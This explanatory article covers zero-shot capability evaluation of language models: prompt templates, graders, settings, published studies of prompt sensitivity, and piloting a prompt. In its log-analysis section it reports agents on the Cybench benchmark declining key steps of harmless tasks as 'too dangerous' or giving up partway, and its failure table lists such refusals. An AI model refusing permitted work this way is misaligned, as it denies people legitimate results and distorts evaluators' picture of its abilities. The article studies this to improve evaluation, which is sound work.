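# Measuring what language models can do with zero-shot prompts: drafting, refining and standardising the prompt, and the errors of small samples

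## What a zero-shot score measures

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies train these models on huge amounts of text, then tune them to follow instructions. Nobody can tell from the finished program what it will be able to do, so people test it. An evaluator collects questions or tasks with known answers, gives each one to the model and counts the correct replies. Developers use these counts to track progress, customers use them to choose between products, and governments use them to judge risk.

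The prompt is the text that the evaluator sends to the model. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without giving solved examples, while a few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question being scored. A chain-of-thought prompt gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, either by showing examples that contain such steps or by simply asking for them. A prompt that asks for the steps without giving solved examples is both zero-shot and chain-of-thought.

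Even a test that only asks a question and marks the reply, as zero-shot testing does, involves a fair number of choices, and most of them can change the score.

### The parts of a test

Here is a complete zero-shot prompt for one short-answer question.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| System message | You are taking a general-knowledge test. |
| Task instruction | Answer the question below with a name, a date or a number. |
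| Item | Which river flows through both Vienna and Budapest? |
| Output format | Put your final answer alone on the last line, after the word "Answer:". |

The system message is a standing instruction that comes before anything the user types. OpenAI now calls it the "developer message", and according to the company's *Prompt engineering*, its models give this text priority over the user's. An evaluator can leave it blank, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs public benchmarks, does for every model. Only the item changes from question to question. The prompt template is the full prompt with an empty slot in place of the river question.

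The output format makes it easier for the grader, meaning the rule, program or model that decides whether an answer is correct, to process the answer. For this prompt, the grader can be a few lines of code that find "Answer:", take what follows, and compare it with a list of accepted answers (Danube, the Danube, Donau). Longer answers need human experts or a second language model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes grading with a model. Domain experts write a marking rubric, the model applies it, and the institute calibrates the model's marks against those of human experts. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adds that the grading model should ideally come from a different family than the model under test, because models tend to favour their own output.

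Even one-word answers can be hard to grade. Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* illustrates few-shot prompting with two solved questions, on the tallest mountain and the largest ocean, followed by an unsolved one on the longest river in the world. In the guide, the model answers "the Amazon". Many reference works give the Nile, so a grader that accepts only the Nile would mark the answer wrong.

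The score also depends on the inference settings, which control how the model generates its reply to a given prompt. Google's *Prompt design strategies* explains the two traditional ones, temperature and the output limit. Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is (a token is a chunk of text about four characters long), and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. The output limit caps the number of tokens in a reply. If it's too low, the reply stops before it reaches the answer, and the grader has no answer to mark.

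Newer models have changed this list. Reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of working before the visible answer, have a setting for how much working they do. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to set this reasoning effort and to remove temperature from their requests, since the model no longer supports it. Evaluators who used to set temperature to zero to get repeatable answers can't do so with this model.

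### The score as an average

Take an invented evaluation: 1,000 short-answer questions on history, geography and science, each with its list of accepted answers, put to two models, A and B, with the template and the grading program just described. For each question the grader gives a mark *g*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The score of model M under template P is the average mark over the *n* items:

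S(M, P) = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Say A answers 700 of the questions correctly and B answers 650. Then S(A, P) = 0.70 and S(B, P) = 0.65.

If the model's output involves chance, a second run may give a slightly different total. The model then has some probability pᵢ of earning the mark on question i, and S estimates the average of these probabilities. Averaging several runs of each question makes the estimate vary less.

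The notation S(M, P) leaves out the settings and the grader because the evaluator has fixed them, but they affect the score as much as P does. Suppose 60 of B's 350 failures were replies like "That would be the Danube", which are correct but lack the word "Answer:" that the grading program looks for. A grader that accepted these replies would give B 710 marks and put it ahead of A, with no change to either model. The strict grader is right if following a format is part of the skill being tested, but not if the evaluator only wants to measure knowledge.

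The statement "B scores 65%" is incomplete because the score belongs to B together with a template, some settings and a grader. In their framework, Carro and colleagues separate the evaluated system's identity (its name, version and architecture) from what they call its operational context (the form of access, configuration settings, available tools, and token or query budget). The statement also needs to identify the exact version of B. OpenAI warns that even snapshots within one model family may respond differently to a prompt, and recommends that developers tie their applications to a dated snapshot.

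### What a model did and what it can do

The scores in a benchmark table measure performance, which is what the model did on one set of items when one evaluator asked in one way. Readers usually want to know about capability, or what the model can do if somebody asks it well.

Correct answers are stronger evidence about a model's ability than failures are. If A answers 700 open questions correctly, then it can answer them, barring lenient marking, lucky guesses or answers memorised from a leaked copy of the test. The 300 failures are much weaker evidence, because A may lack the knowledge, or it may have misread the instruction, run out of tokens, or put the right answer where the grader didn't look. When a model has the knowledge but fails for reasons like these, evaluators call it under-elicitation.

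The AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities, so it tries to measure the highest performance a determined user could reach. To get closer to that level, it works on prompts, adjusts settings, gives models extra training on the domain, gets around safeguards, and builds software tools around them. Even so, it wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim results near that level. A single zero-shot prompt involves far less effort, so its score is best read as something the model managed under stated conditions.

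### How few words can matter

The terms zero-shot and few-shot came into common use with GPT-3. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested the model in three ways: with only an instruction, with one solved example, and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively. The model was not retrained between tests, so the gain of about seven points came from the examples added to the prompt.

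The prompt turned out to matter much more on problems that take several steps. Early in 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that models did much better at arithmetic when the solved examples in the prompt included the working. Kojima, Gu and colleagues then dropped the examples and just asked the model to show its working (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, 2022).

Their procedure used two calls to the model. The first prompt consisted of the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model continued from there. The second prompt repeated all of that, including the working the model had just produced, and added a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A program took the first number in the reply as the answer. These are the percentages for text-davinci-002, then OpenAI's strongest publicly available model, on two sets of arithmetic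 word problems:

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no request for steps | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Zero-shot, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight solved examples with working | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Five words did far more than eight examples without working. Extra text as such doesn't explain it, because when the researchers replaced the sentence with a remark about a good restaurant nearby, the MultiArith score was 17.5. (Requests that differed only in wording also gave noticeably different scores.)

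Asking for steps also changed how models of different sizes compared. With the plain prompt, scores on these problems stayed mostly flat as model size increased. With the request for steps, scores in the main model families rose steeply with size. An evaluator who used only the plain prompt would have concluded that size made almost no difference to arithmetic performance.

Not all of the gains in the paper are gains in reasoning, though. Kojima and colleagues ran most tests a second time with a different answer cue, the bare phrase "The answer is". On MultiArith the change made little difference, and with the bare cue the model scored 22.7 without the request for steps and 79.3 with it. The cue mattered much more on Coin Flip, a task in which people flip a coin or leave it alone and the model must decide whether it is still heads up. Without the request for steps, the model scored 12.8 with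 a cue tailored to the answer format and 53.8 with the bare one. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, so ignorance can't explain the 12.8. Most likely the grading program couldn't use the form in which the replies came. When both prompts use the bare cue, the gain from thinking step by step shrinks from 78.6 points to 34. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for background knowledge, a gain of 42 points becomes a loss of 2.

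### Why evaluators now leave the examples out

Laboratories have since trained models to work through problems step by step without being asked. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written when o3 and o4-mini were its current reasoning models, advised against "think step by step" as unnecessary and sometimes harmful, and suggested trying a prompt without examples first. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, from 2026, recommends starting with the smallest prompt that works, describing the outcome, and letting the model choose how to reach it unless the exact method matters. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, several recent Claude models, including Fable 5.1, may decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning. A sentence similar to the one that roughly quadrupled arithmetic scores in 2022 could therefore lower a model's score now.

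The advice on examples is less uniform. Anthropic says examples are among the most reliable ways to steer format and tone, and reports that a few good ones improve accuracy and consistency. In guidance that covers Gemini 3, Google recommends always including examples and warns that prompts without them are likely to be less effective. So the popularity of zero-shot testing can't be explained by agreement among laboratories that it gets the best results from their models.

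A better explanation is that evaluators want one test they can give to many models, while application developers want the best output from one model and can keep adjusting examples until they get it. Adding examples to a test means choosing which ones, how many and in what order, and those choices may suit one model better than another.

Examples also used to help partly by showing the model what format to answer in. Kojima and colleagues tested a model on arithmetic after giving it examples from a different task, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. These produced 57% of the improvement that arithmetic examples did when the arithmetic test was also multiple-choice, and 13% when the answer had to be a number. A model tuned to follow instructions can usually get the format from a single line, like the one about "Answer:" above.

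Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives more or less this reason. The company, which publishes comparisons of commercial models, tests with clear instructions and no examples because that suits how instruction-tuned chat models work. Epoch AI also omits examples from several of its science and mathematics benchmarks, though it still asks for step-by-step working. Omitting examples affects some models' scores more than others. If Google is right about its own models, a zero-shot test will understate Gemini's ability more than that of a model that examples don't help.

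## How far scores move when only the wording changes

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's score when an evaluator rewords or reformats the prompt without changing its meaning. For example, the evaluator might replace "Answer:" with "ANSWER:", or "Answer the question below" with "Please respond to the following question". It is worrying when the score moves after such changes because they ought to make no difference, unlike adding a request for step-by-step working.

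Published estimates range from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 70 points. The studies tested different models, but a good part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers reworded, how they graded the replies, and which statistic they reported in the abstract.

### Measuring it

The basic experiment is simple. A researcher takes a template and writes several others with the same meaning, or has a language model write them. A person or another model checks that the meaning survived. The target model then answers the same items under every template, with the same settings and the same grader. Suppose models A and B from the invented evaluation give these percentages:

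| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 66 | 71 | 69 | 5 |
| B | 65 | 68 | 67 | 64 | 4 |

The spread is the highest score minus the lowest. Some papers instead report the standard deviation across templates, which depends less on one odd template. A leads under three templates and B leads under template 2, so an evaluator who ran only template 2 would have published a ranking with B ahead.

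With more models, researchers usually summarise the change in order as a rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order, around 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The two common versions, Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau, aren't interchangeable because they can give different values for the same change. Swapping two neighbours in a list of four models lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.8 and Kendall's tau to 0.67.

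Some experiments reword only the template, and others also reword the test questions. Rewording the questions is riskier, because a question can lose the detail that made its answer correct. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models choose between two urgent actions, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to reword 285 questions, with instructions to keep every object, number and option. Two other models then checked the reworded questions, and the study dropped the 23 (8%) that failed the check. On the 262 that passed, the four models tested showed no statistically reliable shift in their choices.

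### Formatting alone

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) report the best-known figure, a 76-point gap between LLaMA-2-13B's scores with the best and worst prompt formats on one task. They kept the words of each prompt the same and changed the separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering of answer options, so "Passage: …" might become "PASSAGE - …". They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

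That figure is the worst case among many tasks. The median spread, which describes an ordinary task, was 7.5 points, about a tenth as large.

Running every format on every item takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also built a program, FormatSpread, that estimates the highest and lowest scores on a fixed budget. It tests formats on small batches of items, using the first half of the budget mostly on formats that seem likely to score highest and the second half mostly on those that seem likely to score lowest. They used it to test 320 formats on GPT-3.5 and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

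Changing the format also changed which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points under one format, the result reversed by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items. An evaluator who used only one format could not have avoided this problem by testing more items.

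But all of these prompts contained one or five solved examples, so the 76 points isn't a zero-shot result. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 250 million model outputs, does include zero-shot prompts. It varies five things together: the phrasing of the instruction, the labels on the answer options, the separators between options, the order of the options, and whether the prompt has solved examples. It covers open models with one to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size). For Mistral 7B, changing the phrasing alone moved accuracy by 8 points, averaged over the other choices. Solved examples narrowed the range of scores but didn't eliminate it, so zero-shot scores seem more sensitive to changes in the prompt, at least with small models.

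In DOVE, one model, OLMoE, scored anywhere from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. But one of the orderings that Habba and colleagues used always put the correct option first, and another always put it last. A model that nearly always picks the first option would score close to 100% on one and close to 0% on the other. Preferring a position is a defect, but it is different from sensitivity to paraphrasing, and an evaluator can deal with it by shuffling the options.

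### Rewording the questions

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models zero-shot, changing vocabulary and grammar separately. To change the vocabulary, they had a Llama model replace words with synonyms. To change the grammar, they used a program to parse each sentence and had the Llama model rearrange it, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average and rearrangement by 1.64.

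The paper concludes that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on grammar, but its own example suggests that part of the drop came from replacing technical terms, which the rewriting model had been told to preserve. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". In the reworded version, the correct option is "Ladder of necessities" and a wrong option, "Homeostatic regulation", has become "Equilibrium regulation", changes that might well make a psychology student hesitate.

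Damaged questions would also explain why the larger models lost more on MMLU (the correlation between size and loss was 0.84). A model that never knew the answer to a question won't score lower when the question gets worse. GPT-OSS-120b fell 9.7 points from 86.1, while Llama 3.2 1B, which started near chance, fell 0.9. Models that had memorised the original wording would produce the same pattern, and these data can't distinguish the two explanations.

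The models' ranking on MMLU hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.98 for synonym changes and 0.99 for grammar changes, because almost all the scores fell together. Rankings were less stable on the other two tests, which covered reading comprehension and clinical questions, with tau between 0.87 and 0.93. On reading comprehension, synonym changes dropped GPT-4.1 Nano from 8th place to 12th. A rewording that lowers scores by three points can therefore change the ranking more than one that lowers every model's score by eight.

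Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, covered more kinds of change and included two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. For each kind, they took the version that did the most damage and averaged its cost over six multiple-choice tests. These are zero-shot losses in percentage points for four of their eight models:

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
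|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words, stray spaces | 6.49 | 9.32 | 7.54 | 9.42 |
| Characters added at start and end | 1.87 | 0.77 | 5.41 | 21.61 |
| Added persona, emotion or explanation | 1.56 | 4.75 | 0.83 | 14.78 |
| Paraphrase | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

The paraphrase row matters most to somebody choosing between two sensible wordings, and its losses are tiny for every model except GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to minimal, so its results probably understate how stable the model can be. The losses in the typo row are large, but the default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo. An evaluator wouldn't send a prompt like that by accident, although some users might.

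In this paper, a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure counts even a swap between two adjacent models, however close their scores were. The rank correlations better show how much the rankings changed. With zero-shot prompts, they ranged from about 0.63 for padding with quotation marks or newlines to 0.91 for the mildest changes.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into two parts. The first comes from some questions being harder than others whatever the wording, and the second from the model answering the same question correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. The second part made up about half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so this part also includes answers that changed by chance, and they therefore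 call it an upper bound on the effect of wording. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 74.3%, but its consistency score was 16.3 points lower, which the paper takes as a sign that many of its correct answers were luck.

### Why one paper reports a gap of 75 points

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded problems from three benchmarks, keeping about 20 versions of each problem, and ran eight open models on them. They report an average gap of 74.7 points between the best and worst case. Phi-4, for example, scored 93.4% on GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) with the original wording, 99.2% in the best case and 38.2% in the worst.

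The best-case score counts a problem as solved if the model solves any version of it, and the worst-case score only if the model solves every version. Neither is the score of a single template, and the gap between them tends to widen as versions are added. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of solving each version of every problem, independently of the other versions. With 20 versions per problem, it would solve all 20 for about 36% of problems (0.95²⁰) and at least one for almost every problem. The gap would be about 64 points, even though each wording would score about 95%.

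The 74.7 can't be compared with the 7.5 of Sclar and colleagues, because it reflects how many problems a model solves whatever the phrasing. That matters to someone who needs reliability on each item. Thakur and colleagues also report the effect of each type of rewrite, which is easier to interpret. Adding whitespace made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, and splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong.

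That last type deserves some suspicion. The paper's example is a problem about the total thickness of four books. The paper prints an abridged version of the rewrite, which includes several questions about the books but none of the measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information, which was correct if the full version also lacked the measurements. One language model approved every rewrite and another graded every answer, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare the approvals or the grades with human judgment.

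### Models that reason before answering

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. The first asked for the answer, the second cast the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and the third demanded only a single letter. These prompts differ far more than paraphrases do. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%.

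Models this close to 100% don't have much room to move, and these older tests may also have been in their training data. The two weakest models scored around 60%, so they had more room, but their scores moved by no more than 1.5 points. One of them, an eight-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, had seemed very sensitive to wording on a newer test of 77 questions, where it scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the same three prompts. That 17-point swing was statistically significant at the usual threshold, but it disappeared on the larger set, where the model scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%.

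Other recent results are mostly similar. *CombEval* (2026) compared models' scores on counting problems in a fixed template with their scores on natural rewrites that a solver program had verified. Every model scored about the same on both. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash still got some problems right in one form and wrong in the other, though the newest and strongest models did this less. *KairosAgent* (2026), on an AI forecasting agent, reports that when the agent's rules for using its tools were rephrased, accuracy rose in two domains and fell in one, by at most 1.95 points.

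The evidence that reasoning itself makes models less sensitive to wording is mixed. In Brittlebench, asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss under the most harmful word-level changes only from 2.79 points to 2.38. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and score how well it followed an instruction. In that test, reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to rewording but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

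Changing a prompt's content, rather than just its wording, can still move scores a lot, even for fairly recent models. In *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with maps and environmental data, replacing one version of the system prompt with another raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 25.8% to 48.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 30.1% to 41.9%. The two versions may differ in what they tell the agent to do, so these gains aren't evidence about the effect of wording alone.

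### Correct answers that the grader misses

A grader that rejects correct answers because of their format can make a model look sensitive to wording. For instance, a grader that checks only the first character will accept "C" under one template and reject "The answer is C" under another.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave five small open models 500 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge and graded each reply by its first character. The models averaged 79.6% under four ordinary prompts but 14.2% under a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, with four of the five doing worse than guessing. Replies to that prompt tended to start with words like "Let" or "First" rather than an answer letter.

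Almost all of the drop came from how the replies were graded, not from the models. When the researchers regraded the same replies with a program that searched for phrases like "the correct answer is", the average rose back to 75.5%. In a second regrading, they appended "Final answer:" to each reply and had the model add one letter, which gave an average of 80.8%.

Some of the sensitivity that remains in their paper may have the same cause. For most of the ten models, ARC-Challenge scores varied by 5 to 18 points across the four ordinary prompts. For a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they varied by 57 points. That model had learned to write out its reasoning before answering, but the grader still read only the first character of its response.

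Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid grading produces much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. For the multiple-choice tests, their conventional method took the answer option to which the model assigned the highest probability, without reading any reply. Sclar and colleagues scored most of their results this way too. In the alternative method, the model wrote an answer and Gemini 2.0 Flash decided whether it matched the correct one.

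On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model grader the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the second method, which is impossible with a deviation that small, so it's presumably a slip for 0.017.) The average Spearman correlation between templates, for the four open models, rose as follows:

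| Benchmark | Probability scoring | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

In this comparison, the models write answers under one method and only supply probabilities under the other, so part of the improvement could come from letting them write. Probability scoring also has a weakness, because an option's probability depends on its wording as well as on whether it's right. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) addresses this by giving each option the score of its best paraphrase.

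A conventional grader can also fix the problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used one that recognised equivalent expressions with algebra software, and its rank correlation was 0.96, the same as the model grader's.

Bad grading accounts for much more of the ARC result than of the GPQA one. GPQA consists of very hard science questions, and a correlation of 0.50 among four models means that changing the template still regularly changed their ranking. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA questions. Bad grading can't explain the changes in these human verdicts. Tentatively, the most likely cause is that a small model has to guess when it can't answer a question, and a small change in wording is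 enough to change its guess.

### Prompts that never state the task

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, blame the bare prompts used in many sensitivity studies. These prompts, in the style of the GPT-3 paper, contain a film review followed by a word like "Sentiment:" and no further instruction, so the model may carry on describing the film. Researchers then compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" instead. If neither word was a likely continuation, both probabilities are minute and the comparison is close to random.

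The researchers compared ten bare prompts with ten full instructions, which named the task and listed the permitted answers, on each of three tasks. They took prompts of both kinds from earlier studies and had GPT-4o generate more where they found too few. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, scored by probability, the bare prompts averaged 51.2% with a standard deviation of 20.7 points, while the full instructions averaged 68.9% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

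They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal activity. The probes worked almost as well under bare prompts as under full ones. So the internal activity mostly contained the answer under either kind of prompt, and the problem arose in the last layers, which turn that activity into output.

Full instructions didn't always help. On AG News, a task of sorting news stories into four topics, models without instruction tuning scored lower under probability scoring with full instructions than with bare prompts, and their scores varied more. When the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 wrote out its answers on that task, full instructions raised the average from 8.6% to 68.0%, but the standard deviation was still 5.2 points, so two evaluators using different but clear prompts could report quite different scores.

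Clearer prompts can also change a ranking. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, tested 15 models with three prompts that ran from generic to specific. More specific prompts gave higher scores, and the typical model's overall score moved by about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. These shifts moved some models by up to seven places, mostly in the middle of the table, where scores were close. The top and bottom groups stayed where they were.

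Both explanations apply less strongly to present-day zero-shot tests than to the older studies, because a present-day test normally states the task, fixes the answer format and takes the answer from the model's written reply. Under these conditions, evaluators testing a strong model should expect a sensible paraphrase to usually move the score by a point or two. A lead of that size under one template is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. Evaluators need to allow a wider margin for small models, or for questions near the limit of what a model can do.

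### When the grader is a model too

A model used as a grader also has a prompt, and rewording that prompt can change the labels it gives. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) had a Gemini model label work tasks as exposed to automation or not, then repeated the labelling on 1,000 tasks with three paraphrases of the instructions. Between 84% and 89% of the labels stayed the same. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) has a model predict, from the wording of one grader's instructions, whether that grader would agree with at least three of five graders with similar instructions.

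Results are better when a model checks a short reply against a known answer, which is much easier than judging exposure to automation. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the grader on ARC-Challenge, average scores barely changed. However, the standard deviation of Gemini's own score across templates was 0.5 points with the GPT grader and 2.0 points with the Gemini grader. Both graders scored the same kind of replies to the same templates, so most of the apparent sensitivity in the 2.0-point figure probably came from the grading.

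Thakur and colleagues found a larger effect. They kept the model that wrote the rewrites but replaced the one that approved them and the one that graded the answers. The share of problems on which at least one rewrite turned a correct answer wrong fell from 45.9% to 36.2%, but the ranking of the tested models by fragility hardly changed.

A grader that is equally harsh under every template lowers all the scores but leaves the spread roughly unchanged. Errors that depend on the style of the reply can change the spread, because templates change style. Checking the grader on a pooled sample of replies can miss these errors, so reviewers need to mark replies from each template separately and compare the grader's error rates across templates.

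## Drafting a prompt and testing it on a few items

Before the real test, an evaluator can try the prompt on a handful of items, read the replies and fix what went wrong. This small first run, called a pilot, can catch many vague instructions and grading faults with little effort.

Most of the official advice on this stage is recent. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Kenya. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is a public summary of a checklist for the institute's own researchers. The institute cites research in which better elicitation, with tools and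 supporting software as well as prompts, improved results as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

The third document is AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced it on 30 January 2026 as a first public draft, open for comment until 31 March. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The Network's July document still links to the January draft, and NIST's November evaluation guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is also a first draft. AI 800-2 is voluntary and covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and reporting the results. The Network takes three design principles from it: scores should be comparable between models, the test should resemble real use, and the cost should be monitored.

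### Writing the first version

Before drafting a prompt, evaluators write down what the test measures. The Network asks them for a precise working definition and a note of what the test leaves out. If the skill has several components, it asks them to measure each one separately, or at least to keep one from distorting the result for another.

Suppose an evaluator wants to test date arithmetic with 300 items. Each item gives two dates, and the right answer is the number of days from the first to the second. This takes two skills, knowing the calendar (leap years included) and counting correctly. The evaluator decides to test both, because somebody planning a lease needs both, and labels the items that involve tricky leap years to score them separately. The written statement reads: "Can the model work out the number of days between two dates in the modern calendar, without tools or reference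 material?" The evaluator will need this precise wording later to settle a disagreement.

The first draft should be the plainest instruction that specifies the task. An extra sentence might help one model and distract another, and if the prompt works badly, it is one more thing to suspect. Here is the draft with its first item filled in:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task instruction | Work out how many days there are between the two dates below. |
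| Item | 3 March 2025, 17 March 2025 |
| Output format | End your reply with the number of days. |

The model has room to write out its working, and the grading program takes the last number in the reply.

The instruction also has to agree with the answer key. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, handled this for open-ended questions. If the marking guidance requires two points from a list of five, the question has to ask for two. If the question asks only for the name of the British prime minister, the guidance shouldn't include the date they took office, because an automated grader may then mark down a reply that gives just the name. The team usually had people or models answer the questions, revised the questions and guidance together, and repeated this two or three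 times. When an answer was hard to grade, they took it as a sign that the guidance needed work.

### Reading every reply

The evaluator now runs about five items and reads every transcript, the full record of what the program sent and what the model returned. The sent text is worth checking first, since a bug that leaves the slot empty or cuts off the end of the instruction can make the model fail.

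Instructions can also conflict with each other. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which instructions about when to decline a question conflicted with the prompts in the software around the model, and accuracy fell. In a zero-shot test, the system message and the task instruction can conflict in the same way.

People often skip reading the model's outputs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) warns against this. The researchers tested AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string. Scores were lower than expected. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had given up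 halfway. They then searched all the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which turned up a few refusals but missed others because the models declined in many different ways. Without reading the transcripts, they would have mistaken these refusals for a lack of skill.

A reply to a zero-shot question is often a paragraph or less, so reading every reply in a pilot takes minutes. For larger runs, Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling transcripts of different lengths, transcripts that hit a token limit, items where repeated attempts gave different results, and cases where a model solved hard items but failed easier ones.

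They also recommend reading some of the replies marked correct, since a grader can make mistakes in the model's favour. In the date test, the grader will accept a reply that goes back and forth between 13 and 14 without giving a final answer, as long as 14 comes last.

### Sorting the failures

The evaluator then works out why each failed item failed. There are six common reasons, and only some of them justify changing the prompt:

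| Failure | What the transcript shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Misread task | A sound answer to a different question, which the wording allows | Reword the instruction |
| Unparseable answer | The right answer, in a place or form the grader can't use | State the format more exactly, or make the grader more flexible |
| Truncation | The reply stops before the answer | Raise the output limit |
| Refusal | The model declines, wrongly says it is unable, or stops partway | Remove wording that makes a harmless task look harmful, and count the remaining refusals separately |
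| Grader error | A correct answer in the requested form that gets no mark | Correct the grader or the key, and regrade the saved replies |
| Wrong answer | The model understood the question and got it wrong | None |

Repairing a prompt is legitimate when the failure has nothing to do with the skill described in the written statement. A failure therefore counts as a misreading only if a competent person could have read the instruction the same way. If the instruction was clear and the model did not follow it, rewording it until the model does may hide a real weakness.

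The fix also has to suit the cause. Asking for a shorter reply would prevent truncation, but it might also remove reasoning steps that the model needs. Raising the output limit avoids that risk, though it may cost more.

Some refusals usually remain after the evaluator has fixed the wording, and according to the Network, no robust method exists for avoiding unintended ones. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen often find it useful to look at both the model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempted. If a model refuses 30 of the 300 date items and gets 189 right, it scores 63% on the first measure and 70% on the second. The second is closer to what the model can do if the refused items were about as hard as the others. If the model mostly refused the hard ones, 70% is too high.

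Grader errors can be large enough to change a test's conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, overly strict confidence intervals in the grading understated another model's performance by 17%.

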